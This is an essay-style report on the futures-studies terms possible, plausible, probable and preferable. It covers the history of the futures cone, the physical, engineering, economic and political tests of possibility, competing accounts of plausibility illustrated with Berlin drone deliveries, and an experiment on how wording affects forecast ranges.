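# Possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures in reasoning about technology

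## What the four words mean and where the distinction comes from

People can judge a future, meaning any described later state or course of events, to be possible, plausible, probable or preferable. The terms come from futures studies, the field that examines how societies and technologies may develop. A future is possible if nothing rules it out. It is plausible if it fits present understanding of how the world works and there is a credible path to it from the present. It is probable if it is likely, and preferable if it is better than the alternatives according to someone's values.

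A crewed landing on Mars by the end of 2035 is physically possible. Robotic craft have been landing there since the 1970s, and no physical law forbids landing a heavier and more delicate cargo such as a crew. The landing is also plausible, though parts of the mission are untested. The heaviest rovers to land there so far weighed about a tonne, and a crew would need a far larger lander. Nobody has yet spent as long in space on one trip as the journey there and back would take. The landing is not probable, because launch windows open only about every twenty-six months, so few remain before the deadline, and nobody has landed even an empty prototype of a crew vehicle on the planet. Whether the landing is preferable is a separate question, since an enthusiast for settling other planets and a taxpayer who would rather pay for hospitals can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether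 it would be a good thing.

In ordinary speech, the words have similar meanings. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, found that foresight professionals often use "probable", "possible" and "plausible" interchangeably, and argued that distinguishing them would improve foresight work.

### From futuribles to the cone

The French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel took up one of the field's founding words, *futuribles*, in the 1960s. It is a contraction of the French for "possible" and "futures", according to the *General Presentation* of the foresight centre Futuribles. In *Futuribles*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, de Jouvenel (1965) held that there can be no science of the future, although there are rigorous ways of thinking about it. He used "futurible" for a state of affairs that one can picture developing from the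 present one, so his word is closer to today's "plausible" than to "possible". Godet (2010) contrasts futuribles with *futurables*, or desirable futures, and adds that the French school of foresight cares more about futurables.

The usual trio in English was possible, probable and preferable. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, cites two papers for it by Roy Amara of the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation. The first is *The Futures Field* (1974) and the second is from 1981. The three words also described three kinds of work, since some futurists explored possible futures, others analysed probable ones and others tried to shape preferable ones. Norman Henchey, a Canadian futurist, discussed four classes in 1978, adding "plausible". The trio had no word for futures between "nothing rules it out" and "it will likely happen", which make up most of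 what a planner has to think about.

The cone diagram came from the US military. Taylor (1990), in *Creating Strategic Visions*, described an elective course at the US Army War College that used a "Cone of Plausibility" to help officers used to thinking days, weeks or months ahead think decades ahead. Gall, Vallet and Yannou (2022), in *How to visualise futures studies concepts*, think that a group in the US Department of Defense most likely drew the first version in late 1986. In Taylor's 1993 edition, the cone widens from "today" (1990) to 2025, with four scenarios running through it and four "wild cards", improbable events with large effects, outside it. Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold, writing about the future of health in 1994, put Henchey's four classes into the cone. Joseph Voros, then a foresight analyst at Swinburne University in Australia, began using an early version in 2000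 and published his own in 2003 and 2017.

In 2024 the Journal of Futures Studies republished a 1974 working paper by the Thai scholar Somporn Sangchai, with an introduction that credits him, rather than others, with inventing the cone. The paper does contain an idea that later versions rely on, that wanted and unwanted futures "cut across possible and probable futures". But Sangchai separated probable from possible futures by distance in time, placing probable ones 5 to 10 years away and possible ones 11 to 25. Later usage rightly dropped these time ranges, since an unlikely event such as a reactor accident could happen next week, and sunrise is still almost certain thirty years from now.

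### Voros's definitions

Voros attaches a verb to each class. Possible futures "might" happen, because someone may one day have knowledge that nobody has yet; his example is warp drive, the faster-than-light travel of science fiction. Plausible futures "could" happen, given what people now understand of physical laws and social processes. Probable futures are "likely to" happen, usually because current trends lead towards them. Preferable futures "should" happen. The opposite class, un-preferred futures, should not happen, and his example is climate change.

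He adds three more classes to these four. "Potential" futures include everything after the present moment, even what nobody has imagined. "Preposterous" futures are those that people dismiss as ridiculous or impossible. The "projected" future is the single continuation of business as usual. For a few years he also had a class for the "predicted" future, which somebody claims *will* happen, but he dropped it because it tended to make people less open-minded, contrary to the diagram's purpose.

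Voros asks readers to treat the classes as nested, with probable futures inside the plausible ones and plausible futures inside the possible ones. His wording does not quite support this. If possible futures are those that depend on knowledge nobody yet has, then plausible futures, which need no such knowledge, are not possible. A University of Turku blog post (2023) has a definition that works better here. An event is possible if it does not contradict what we know, or if it follows from a coherent and somewhat credible account of the situation. Every plausible event then counts as possible, because the test for possibility is less strict. In what follows, "possible" means "not ruled out", and each use needs a note of what might rule the future out: logic, physical law, engineering, cost or politics.

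"Preferable" depends on what people value, while the other classes depend on what people believe about the world, so it does not fit into the nest. In Voros's account it can overlap any of the others, from the projected future out to the preposterous, as long as somebody can imagine the future in question. But among the fourteen cones that Gall and colleagues collected, the one by the designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby puts the preferable where the probable meets the plausible, and one made for teaching about climate change puts the desirable between the plausible and the possible. Either placement implies that what people want is fairly likely, or at least within reach, which is a factual claim nobody has argued for.

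"Probable" is also ambiguous. Hancock (2019), in *Futures thinking can pay off*, remarks that the probable future "may be neither likely nor preferable". A probable future can be unlikely only if "probable" means the future one gets by extending present trends, which is how much of the field uses the word. Such a future can be unlikely because trends break. Even the likeliest of twenty detailed scenarios can have a probability of only 10 percent. In this report, "probable" means likely on a stated probability, and "more likely than not" means above 50 percent.

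All of these are judgements that people make in the present, so they change as knowledge does. Voros's standard example is the Apollo 11 Moon landing, which passed through most of his classes, from preposterous to projected, before it became history. The laws of physics permitted a Moon landing in 1869 as much as in 1969, so anyone who thought in 1869 that they forbade it was wrong. But calling it implausible was a fair judgement on the evidence of the day, because no rocket was anywhere near powerful enough to carry people into space. A fair judgement of plausibility can go out of date, even though what is physically possible stays the same. This lends some support to the advice in an earlier post by Voros, *On examining Preposterous! futures*, to look for the unspoken assumption behind a claim that something will "never" happen and check whether it still holds.

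### What a claim needs before anyone can judge it

"People will live on Mars" is too vague to be judged possible, plausible, probable or preferable. It first needs a defined outcome, a date and a set of conditions.

The outcome has to be specific enough that observers could agree on whether it had happened. If the outcome is people "living" there, for example, it has to be clear whether a crew of four on a thirty-day visit counts. Loosely worded outcomes often hide a change of subject. Hancock (2019), in *We face alternative health futures*, complains that many people who call themselves health futurists study the future of the health care system rather than the future of health. A forecast of more hospital technology may be correct but give little indication of whether people will be well.

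The date matters most for probability. Suppose an event has a 2 percent chance of happening in each year that it has not happened yet. The chance that it happens within *n* years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 17 percent over nine years and about 51 percent over thirty-five. The event is improbable by the earlier date and more likely than not by the later one, even though nothing about the technology differs between the two calculations. Two people who disagree about whether something "will happen" may only have different deadlines in mind.

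Conditions state what else the speaker assumes. A person can consistently think a Mars landing unlikely on present budgets but likely if a government spends on it as the United States spent on Apollo, because these are different claims. Forecasters call a claim with an explicit "if" a conditional forecast. For claims about possibility, the condition is the kind of constraint being considered. Something may be possible under physical law but impossible at any price a buyer would pay.

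Calling a future preferable also requires saying who prefers it. In their revised cone, Gall and colleagues label the preferred future "by Group X due to Reasons Y+Z", so anyone who uses the diagram has to name the group and its reasons.

### Which inferences hold

Once a claim has these parts, it is fairly easy to say what follows from what.

| Inference | Does it hold? | Reason or counterexample |
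|---|---|---|
| Probable, so plausible, so possible | Yes | The classes are nested. |
| Impossible, so implausible, so improbable | Yes | This is the same nesting read from the outside in. |
| Possible, so probable | No | Airships carried passengers across the Atlantic on a timetable in the 1930s, so a regular service is clearly possible. Few people would bet on one by 2030. |
| Plausible, so probable | No | Five battery chemistries may each have a credible path to the largest market share in 2040. At most one of them can have a better than even chance. |
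| Implausible, so impossible | No | A Moon landing had no credible path in 1869, and it happened a century later. |
| Preferable, so probable | No | Almost everyone would welcome a single-dose vaccine that ended malaria by 2030. There is little reason to expect one. |
| Probable, so preferable | No | Criminals will very likely still be using cloned voices for telephone fraud in 2030, and hardly anyone else wants that. |

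Where one of these words implies another, it does so only when both are applied to the same claim, with the same date and the same body of evidence. For example, someone can call a technology implausible by 2030 and probable by 2100 without contradiction.

It is easy to go from calling a technology possible to treating it as probable because the change happens in stages. Someone shows that nothing rules the technology out, others accept this, and later in the discussion people treat it as something to expect. Sceptics make the corresponding mistake when they go from calling a technology implausible to treating it as impossible. Both mistakes can start from a true claim.

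People may move so readily from preferable to probable because a similar argument is reasonable. What people want affects what they do, and what they do affects what happens. De Jouvenel's group held that the future depends on present choices, which in turn depend on people's opinions about the future. Sangchai went further, writing that predictions of desirable futures are self-fulfilling and predictions of undesirable ones self-defeating. That is too strong as a general rule, because people can also hear an optimistic prediction and decide they needn't act, or hear a pessimistic one and give up. Sangchai partly concedes this when he says that people must act to reach the futures they want and cannot merely wish for them. Wanting a future makes it more probable only if people act on that desire, so an honest forecaster has to base the forecast on who will act, with what means and against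 whose opposition, rather than on the preference itself.

Likelihood and desirability can vary separately, so they form a grid with examples in every cell. The placements below are rough, and "wanted" means wanted by most people.

| | Wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | Solar panels supply a larger share of the world's electricity in 2030 than in 2025 | More armed groups use attack drones in 2030 than in 2025 |
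| **Unlikely** | Fusion plants supply 1 percent of the world's electricity by 2035 | A cloned human child is born by 2030 |

A person who treats hopes as forecasts will see little outside the top left and bottom right cells, which hold likely developments that are welcome and unlikely ones that are not. Most of the decisions to be made concern the other two cells. People need to prepare for attack drones or prevent them. For fusion, the question is whether more effort would move it up a row, and whether that would be worth the money.

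### Objections to the cone

The diagram has become standard in the field, but it has also drawn a good deal of criticism. Gall and colleagues collect the main complaints: the categories are too rigid, the outer edge excludes the ridiculous, the diagram remains tied to probability, and time runs in a straight line. Their redrawn cone addresses some of these with a porous edge, paths that bend, and an "unknown unknown" that sits outside with no path leading to it. They accept the straight timeline as a limitation that no version they found has overcome. They also compared versions of the cone on eleven characteristics and found differences on nine.

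Chambers makes a more political objection in *Around the future in eighty worlds*. She notes that the cone is usually drawn opening forward from a single present at its point, as though everyone stood in the same place and had the same past. She links this to the diagram's origins in military and corporate planning, and asks whether the shape has become one more way of colonising the future. Epaminondas Christophilopoulos, one of the writers she draws on, asks whose perspective sits at the tip and proposes many cones, each belonging to somebody and each facing both past and future. Other critics draw time as a baobab tree, with many pasts as roots and several presents as branches, and keep the cone as only one of three ways to picture the futures that grow from it. A group of design researchers proposes a workshop exercise in which participants look through a paper cone from both ends and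 then wear it in the corner as a dunce's cap.

Chambers's best example is the Moon landing, which Voros also uses. It is usually described as a wanted future that came true. But civil rights activists protested at the time against spending millions on Apollo while many Americans could not afford food or housing, and Gil Scott-Heron made the same complaint in "Whitey on the Moon". For them, the landing moved from preposterous to projected without ever becoming preferable.

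The strength of this objection depends on which of the four words it is applied to. For "preferable" it is correct, and a cone with one unlabelled preferred region leaves out the most important fact about that region. The objection also has some force for "plausible", because what seems credible depends on what the person judging knows, and a room of officers or executives will share blind spots. It has much less force against "possible" in the sense of physical law. The protesters and NASA's engineers disagreed about what the rocket was worth, but they didn't need to disagree about whether it could fly.

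## How to judge whether a technology is possible

It makes sense to check whether logic, physical law, engineering, cost or politics rules out a technology, in that order. Estimating the cost of a machine is pointless if it would break a law of physics.

### Kinds of possibility

A technology is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. Some reasonable-sounding proposals fail even this test. For example, a proof that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that no computer program, however fast the computer running it, can tell for every program and every input whether that program will eventually stop.

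Physical possibility also requires consistency with the laws of nature and with the amount of matter and energy available. A machine that holds typed conversations by looking up each reply in a complete list of possible conversations can be described without contradiction. But if a speaker has only ten sensible choices for each word, a hundred-word exchange can go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in which to store them. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) quotes the philosopher Alasdair Urquhart on the general point that some machines exist mathematically although nobody could physically construct them.

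Engineering possibility depends on what people can build with techniques they have or could develop by the date in question. Nordmann complains that many promises about nanotechnology rest on the unexamined assumption that whatever is physically possible is also technically possible. For example, a space elevator, a cable from the equator to beyond geostationary orbit that vehicles would climb, breaks no physical law. Individual carbon nanotubes may be strong enough for their weight, but nobody knows how to make a cable of that strength tens of thousands of kilometres long.

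The economic test is whether anyone with the money would spend it on the technology. A book review on the website Fourmilab gives the example of a particle accelerator circling the Earth at the equator, which engineers could almost certainly build given unlimited funds and a few decades. It would be about 1,500 times as long as the Large Hadron Collider, the longest so far, and no government is likely to pay for it.

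Political possibility depends on whether the people whose consent a project needs will give it. Germany's last three nuclear power stations were working and selling electricity in April 2023, when the law obliged their owners to shut them down. Such barriers can disappear quickly, because a parliament can repeal a law. A government can also fund a project that fails the economic test, as the United States did with Apollo, which no private buyer would have paid for.

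It can be hard to tell which constraint stopped a project. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that Charles Babbage failed to complete a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century because nobody could yet make the cogs precisely enough. But the Science Museum in London has since built one of Babbage's simpler calculating machines, Difference Engine No. 2, to tolerances that his contemporaries could achieve, and it works. For that machine, at least, money and management look like the more serious obstacles, though nobody has yet built his more ambitious Analytical Engine.

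### Ways to show that something is possible

The best evidence that a technology is possible is a working example of that same technology. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was physically possible, but not that people could build an aeroplane. A prototype is stronger evidence than a natural example, but weaker than a product in daily use. Engineers grade this progress with Technology Readiness Levels, a scale that usually runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) applies a version of the scale to self-driving cars. It puts them at level 6 in 2007, when several completed a test course for the US defence research agency DARPA, and at level 7 or 8 by 2015, when some US states allowed tests on public roads. They reached level 9 or 10 by 2024, when Waymo was running a limited commercial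 service of driverless taxis in San Francisco, more than a decade after the DARPA demonstration.

Where there is no working instance, people can sometimes show that known laws permit a design. The engineer Eric Drexler calls this exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he describes it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" and separates it from predicting what people will do. His model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who worked out in 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. Tsiolkovsky's central result was the rocket equation,

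Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁),

where Δv is the change of speed that the rocket can achieve, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its masses before and after burning the propellant. In modern figures, getting to orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.4. The rocket must therefore start about 8.5 times as heavy as it finishes. Propellant can make up 88 percent of the launch mass, which leaves 12 percent for tanks, engines and cargo. That is a tight budget but a feasible one, and dropping empty tanks on the way makes it easier.

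Tsiolkovsky could argue that such a rocket was possible without knowing how to manufacture it. As Drexler explains in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), engineers of the early twentieth century lacked the skills to build large aerospace vehicles but could estimate fairly accurately how strong and how heavy large aluminium structures would be. The method does not predict whether or when anyone will build a technology, or at what price. Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), which announces a lecture by Drexler, fairly describes the method as answering "a limited yet illuminating range of questions".

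Drexler makes the same kind of case for atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would build objects by positioning individual molecules. His case is weaker than Tsiolkovsky's because such a calculation can be wrong if it omits a relevant effect, and few effects matter for a rocket. The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that the "fingers" of a molecular assembler would be too fat and too sticky to put atoms where they were wanted. Drexler replied that his designs do not use such fingers. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible or when, if ever, anyone might develop it.

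Failing to find an obstacle is the weakest support for a claim that a technology is possible, and how much support it gives depends on who looked and how hard. Someone who has never heard of thermodynamics will find no obstacle to a perpetual motion machine. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, the philosopher Joel Katzav criticises the common definition on which a claim is possible if nobody recognises that existing knowledge excludes it. He would call a prediction possible only if it is consistent with knowledge that is roughly right about the basic way things are, whether or not anyone has noticed a conflict.

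### Shown possible, shown impossible, and neither

For many proposed technologies, nobody has shown either that they are possible or that they are impossible. In *Varieties of Possibility*, Betz (2009), a philosopher who writes mainly about climate prediction, describes a dilemma between two rules for such cases. "Modal inductivism" counts a future as possible only once someone has shown that it is, so it can miss the worst case if nobody has yet established that it is possible. "Modal falsificationism" counts a future as possible until someone has shown that it isn't, so it lets in anything too vague or too novel to refute.

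*What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010) proposes reporting which claims people have shown to be possible, which they have shown to be impossible, and which they have merely stated, instead of calling them all "possible". The proposal is meant for systems, such as the global climate, that nobody can reliably describe with probabilities. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz 2016) explains that showing a hypothesis to be impossible is the stronger result, because it means showing that the hypothesis is false given background knowledge, while showing it to be possible means only that it is consistent with that knowledge and may or may not be true. Both results depend on knowledge that may turn out to be mistaken.

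Tsiolkovsky's work showed that orbital flight was possible decades before anyone achieved it. Perpetual motion machines are known to be impossible. It is probably still unsettled whether atomically precise manufacturing is possible, although Drexler would say it has been shown to be.

Katzav gives an example from climate science of how easily the third class can be misread. The Atlantic overturning circulation is the system of currents that carries warm surface water north. Climate models from about 2010 could simulate its collapse this century only if modellers added about ten times the amount of fresh water that, by the best estimates, had caused past collapses. The absence of a collapse from ordinary runs did not rule one out, because nobody had a well-supported estimate of how this limitation affected the models' predictions.

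Dethier (2023), in *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models*, opposes replacing probabilities with possibilities when interpreting climate models, and holds that false simplifications alone don't make a model unreliable. Katzav answers that his worry was instead that scientists have to rely on the models themselves to work out what the models' successes imply. Betz's classes are useful whoever is right, because even a forecaster who gives a probability should know whether it concerns a design that someone has checked or an idea that nobody has yet tried to refute.

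### Errors in both directions

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had done most to reveal the structure of the atom, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from it as "moonshine". Physicists in Chicago started the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in 1942. Rutherford was right about the reactions he knew, which took more energy to produce than anyone could get out of them. But Clarke explains that he overlooked the possibility that someone might discover a different kind of reaction, such as fission. In Betz's terms, Rutherford put a claim in the second class when it belonged in the third.

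Clarke calls this a failure of imagination. The expert has the known facts right but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke contrasts it with a failure of nerve, in which the facts are already available but the expert will not accept the conclusion they support. His example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible after others had published the basic facts of aeronautics. Failures of nerve are easier to guard against, because a critic can point to the published work. The best protection against a failure of imagination is Voros's advice to look for the assumption behind a "never".

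Clarke also uses "failure of imagination" for the mistake of doubting that a technology would be useful, which is separate from doubting that it could work. In a talk around 1970, he applied the phrase to the chief engineer of the British post office, who thought Britain didn't need the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys.

According to Clarke's First Law, an elderly and distinguished scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Clarke supports this with famous mistakes, which don't show how often such scientists are right. For example, those who dismissed perpetual motion machines have always been right.

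Overly optimistic predictions about technology attract less ridicule than overly pessimistic ones, perhaps because no particular day marks a technology's failure to arrive. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules from a fusion reaction after its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered aeroplane. Engineers flew a working reactor on a bomber, though it did not drive the engines, and President Kennedy then cancelled the programme. Neither project violated a law of physics. Clarke was also too optimistic when he said in his talk that ultra-intelligent machines would probably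 exist by 2001.

### "Not yet done" and "cannot be done" in AI

AI researchers regularly publish tests on which current systems do badly, and readers can easily mistake low scores for permanent limits. In the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for example, the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. When François Chollet and colleagues described the test in May 2025, the best score for an AI system was 3.0 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 95.0 percent in its own table of results.

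The low score was good evidence about what systems could do in May 2025, but very weak evidence that computers can't solve these puzzles. People can solve them, so some physical systems can. To show that computers can't would have required a separate argument, such as Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

If OpenAI's figure is right, the rise shows that a computer can score well on this test and that anyone who took 3 percent for a ceiling was mistaken. It does not show that the system can do other things people find easy, because developers can train a system on puzzles of the same type. Nor does it show that the next unsolved test will be solved in another sixteen months. Scores cannot go above 100 percent, so the trend has little room to continue. The table also doesn't give the cost of using the same ability in ordinary work.

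The human brain is a working instance of human-level intelligence, as birds were of flight. It shows that physics allows intelligence of that level, but not that engineers can reproduce it in a computer or afford to. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, has no working instance. The usual argument that it is possible is that a computer can be bigger than a skull allows and send signals faster than a brain does. This resembles exploratory engineering, but there is no design to check, so it is much weaker than Tsiolkovsky's argument.

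### From "if" to "then"

Even a sound proof that a technology is possible gives nobody a reason to act until they know something about how likely it is and what is at stake. Nordmann accuses ethicists of skipping this step, a fault he calls the "if and then" syndrome. They begin a sentence by suggesting that a technology might arrive, then treat its arrival as settled and call for a response. For example, it is fair to reason that *if* people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. When the "if" is dropped, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is treated as already complicit in murder. Nordmann adds that ethical concern is scarce, so attention given to incredible futures is taken away from technologies that are changing people's lives now.

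He finds another example in the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Paralysed patients could spell out 2 bits of text per minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Neither obvious way of extending the trend gives that date. Adding the same number of bits each year gives about 22 letters a minute by 2020, while multiplying by twenty every four years reaches normal speech by about 2013. The guess still turned out better than the reasoning behind it, since in 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the normal speed. These devices decode the brain's signals for moving the mouth and throat, so their success does not resolve Nordmann's separate doubt about whether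 a machine could ever read a thought.

Nordmann also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann calls this an inference from lack of certainty to equal probability. That seems unfair, because Bostrom asked readers to consider a possibility and did not claim that it was as likely as not. Nordmann's own test is whether a future is "incredible". Rutherford illustrates the weakness of this test, since what an expert finds incredible depends partly on what nobody has discovered yet.

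Defenders of speculative ethics reply that the likelihood of an outcome shouldn't determine how much attention it gets. If an outcome would be bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can justify preparing for it even when it is very unlikely, although how far to take this with tiny probabilities is a hard problem. They add that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance when they are choosing what to develop. Rahwan and colleagues describe the same difficulty as the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can steer a technology most easily when they know least about its effects.

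The defenders have the stronger argument about attention, since nobody can decide that a future deserves none without first giving it some. But Nordmann is right that the conclusion has to keep the "if", and some writers who see a use for speculation agree with him that it supports only modest conclusions. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, accepts speculation about future technologies as long as those who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge they are relying on, but he denies that it is applied ethics. According to an opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School, idealised, imaginary technologies can yield theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations. This goes too far, since a merely possible danger can justify a cheap precaution, such as paying a few chemists to check whether Drexler's machines could work. It would take much more than possibility to justify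 reorganising an economy around those machines.

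## How to judge whether a future is plausible

A future may be possible but have no credible way of coming about. In *Understanding “plausibility”*, Urueña López (2019) notes that people require scenarios about new technologies to be plausible, yet do not agree on what plausibility means or how to test it. At least five accounts of plausibility are in use. They are easier to compare when applied to the same example, such as the invented claim that drones will deliver a quarter of all parcels in Berlin in 2040.

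### Five accounts of plausibility

Most people would probably start by asking how well a future fits what they already know. In the cognitive scientists Connell and Keane's (2006) model of how people judge plausibility, a highly plausible scenario fits prior knowledge well. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) sets a similar standard for planners: a scenario should have enough evidence behind it to count as "occurrable". The Berlin claim is somewhat more plausible because drones have carried blood to Rwandan hospitals since 2016, but somewhat less plausible because most Berliners live in flats and have no garden where a drone could put a parcel down.

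This account lets critics argue about particular facts. But it favours futures that resemble the past, because present knowledge is mostly about what has already happened. Judgements based on it can also go out of date, as the one about a Moon landing did. The climate website Skeptical Science points out that a century dominated by coal seemed much more plausible in the mid-2000s than it does now.

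On another account, a future is plausible if its probability exceeds some low threshold, say 5 percent. A good argument for this is that anyone who picks four futures out of thousands to plan for has already judged them too likely to ignore, and a number would let others check that judgement. But whether a scenario passes depends on how much detail it includes. "Drones deliver 20 to 30 percent of Berlin's parcels in 2040" might have a 6 percent chance and pass. Adding the leading company and the year the city changed its rules would lower the chance below 5 percent, although these details may make the path to the outcome clearer.

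*The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) reviews how risk analysts use the word "plausibility" and concludes that it combines a judgement of likelihood with a judgement of the knowledge supporting it. The paper recommends stating both, with the likelihood given as an imprecise probability, such as a range. In a simple example from a University of Stavanger transcript (2025), an analyst puts the chance of a deadly event below 1 percent and adds that the knowledge behind this figure is strong. For the Berlin drones, the estimate might be 1 to 10 percent, and the knowledge behind it is weak because nobody has run a service on anything like that scale.

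An analyst who reports both a probability and the evidence behind it has little need for the word "plausible". Reporting both is useful because a low probability based on guesswork is a reason to find out more, while one based on decades of records may be a reason to stop worrying.

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle instead started from disbelief, in a theory he developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Derbyshire explains it in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*. The decision-maker imagines an outcome and asks how surprised he or she would be if it happened, given how the world looks today. Surprise ranges from zero, for an outcome that nothing obvious would prevent, to a maximum, for one that seems impossible.

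Degrees of surprise, unlike probabilities, do not have to add up to a fixed total. Suppose a planner thinks that drones, pavement robots or parcel lockers could each become the main way of delivering parcels in Berlin, and gives them probabilities that add up to 1. If a colleague then suggests cargo bikes, the planner can give them a probability only by lowering at least one of the other three. On Shackle's scale, all four can have zero surprise, because noticing a new rival does not put an obstacle in the way of the others. Derbyshire thinks this helps to settle the argument for plausibility over probability. That seems too quick, since a forecaster can reserve some probability for unlisted outcomes, although Shackle rejected this device as well. A drawback of his scale is that if all four rivals score zero, it does not help the planner decide which deserves the most money.

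Shackle expected people to focus on one gain and one loss for each strategy, rather than weigh every outcome. These would be the gain and the loss that most draw their attention, given both their size and how surprising they would be. A company thinking of building landing pads on Berlin's roofs might focus on dominating the market, which would be mildly surprising, and on a night curfew that left the pads idle for half the day, which would hardly be surprising. A permanent ban on every kind of drone would be a bigger loss, but so surprising that the company would not focus on it.

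Shackle meant his theory for what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances they were made in, so nobody can repeat them and count the results. Derbyshire's example is the oil company Shell's decision in the 1970s to cut refining capacity. In a letter to Shell's chief economist, Shackle wrote of an "essential unity" between his theory and the company's scenario work.

The remaining account treats plausibility as an agreement. Eidinow and Ramirez, in *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, describe how people reach one. One person offers a story about the future, and a second asks how it could actually come about. The first revises it, perhaps several times, until both find it plausible. They then take it to a third person, whose objections lead to another version. Eidinow and Ramirez compare this with debugging software before release. Selin (2014),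 in *Negotiating Plausibility*, reports on NanoFutures, a national American project that aimed to develop plausible visions of a future with nanotechnology and to find out which the public preferred.

Such conversations bring out obstacles that one person would miss. A courier, a tenant and an air traffic controller would each find a different problem with the Berlin story. But a group can also agree on something false. Eidinow and Ramirez themselves say that a story persuades partly because it feels right to people who share a culture, and they note that one of the earliest meanings of "plausibility", from 1558, was a disposition to approve. Agreement is good evidence that a story has survived the objections of the people in the room, but it does not make the story plausible.

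These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Fit with present knowledge, including knowledge of how a future could come about, is still the best definition of plausibility. Shackle's question and a conversation with well-chosen critics can help identify obstacles to that future, and a likelihood range with a note on the evidence is a good way to report the result. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, similarly want planners to combine plausibility and probability. Only the threshold account is hard to accept as a definition, because it makes a scenario less plausible whenever someone adds detail about how it could happen.

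### How scenario planners use the word

Judging plausibility has a specific role in "intuitive logics", the standard method of scenario planning in many fields. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) set out the method's eight stages in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. The right-hand column applies the stages to the Berlin example.

| Stage | What participants do | Berlin drones |
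|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the issue | Should a parcel company build landing pads on roofs? |
| 2 | List the driving forces | Battery weight, couriers' wages, crashes, noise complaints, elections |
| 3 | Link the forces into clusters, each leading to one outcome whose direction stays open | Batteries, wages and crashes lead to the cost of a drone delivery compared with a van |
| 4 | Give each cluster "the two most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes | A third of the cost of a van, or four times the cost |
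| 5 | Rank the clusters by uncertainty and impact, and keep the top two | Cost, and the hours in which drones may fly |
| 6 | Cross the two pairs of outcomes to make a grid of four | Cheap or expensive flights, with long or short flying hours |
| 7 | Note the main features of each quadrant | Cheap flights with short hours: drones queue on the roofs each morning |
| 8 | Write a story explaining how each one comes about | Tenants in one district win a court case over noise, and the city limits flights everywhere |

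Stage 4 matters most here because the later stages build on its answers. If the two ends are too close together, all four stories will describe much the same middling future, however well written they are.

Advocates of the method ask for plausible rather than probable outcomes because they think probability ties people to past frequencies, while plausibility leaves room for extremes. But Walton, O'Kane and Ruwhiu, cited by Derbyshire and colleagues, found that participants in scenario exercises judge plausibility by "what has gone on before". If so, asking for plausible outcomes would tie people to the past much as asking for probable ones does.

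### An experiment with three words

Derbyshire and colleagues tested this in September 2021. They used the online platform Prolific to recruit native English speakers with a degree or equivalent qualification, and paid them £3 each. The final sample had 264 people, after they excluded another 19 for incoherent estimates, such as a low value that was higher than the high one.

After a short training exercise, each participant studied two sets of cause-and-effect diagrams like those of Stage 3, one about deaths from COVID-19 in England and the other about UK house prices. For each participant, one set was simple and the other was complex, with more forces and more links between them. The participants also saw a current value for each subject: 2,989 deaths in August 2021 and a median house price of £264,244. They then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for the median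 house price in August 2022.

Each group of about 88 people answered the same question with one word changed, giving "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" high and low values. The researchers expected "surprising" to produce the widest gap between high and low and "probable" the narrowest. They also expected wider gaps from the complex diagrams. The average gaps were as follows.

| | "Probable" | "Plausible" | "Surprising" |
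|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, simple diagram | 5,123 | 4,032 | 39,935 |
| COVID-19 deaths, complex diagram | 5,172 | 10,739 | 10,120 |
| House price, simple diagram | £66,413 | £100,123 | £174,251 |
| House price, complex diagram | £85,378 | £82,857 | £212,619 |

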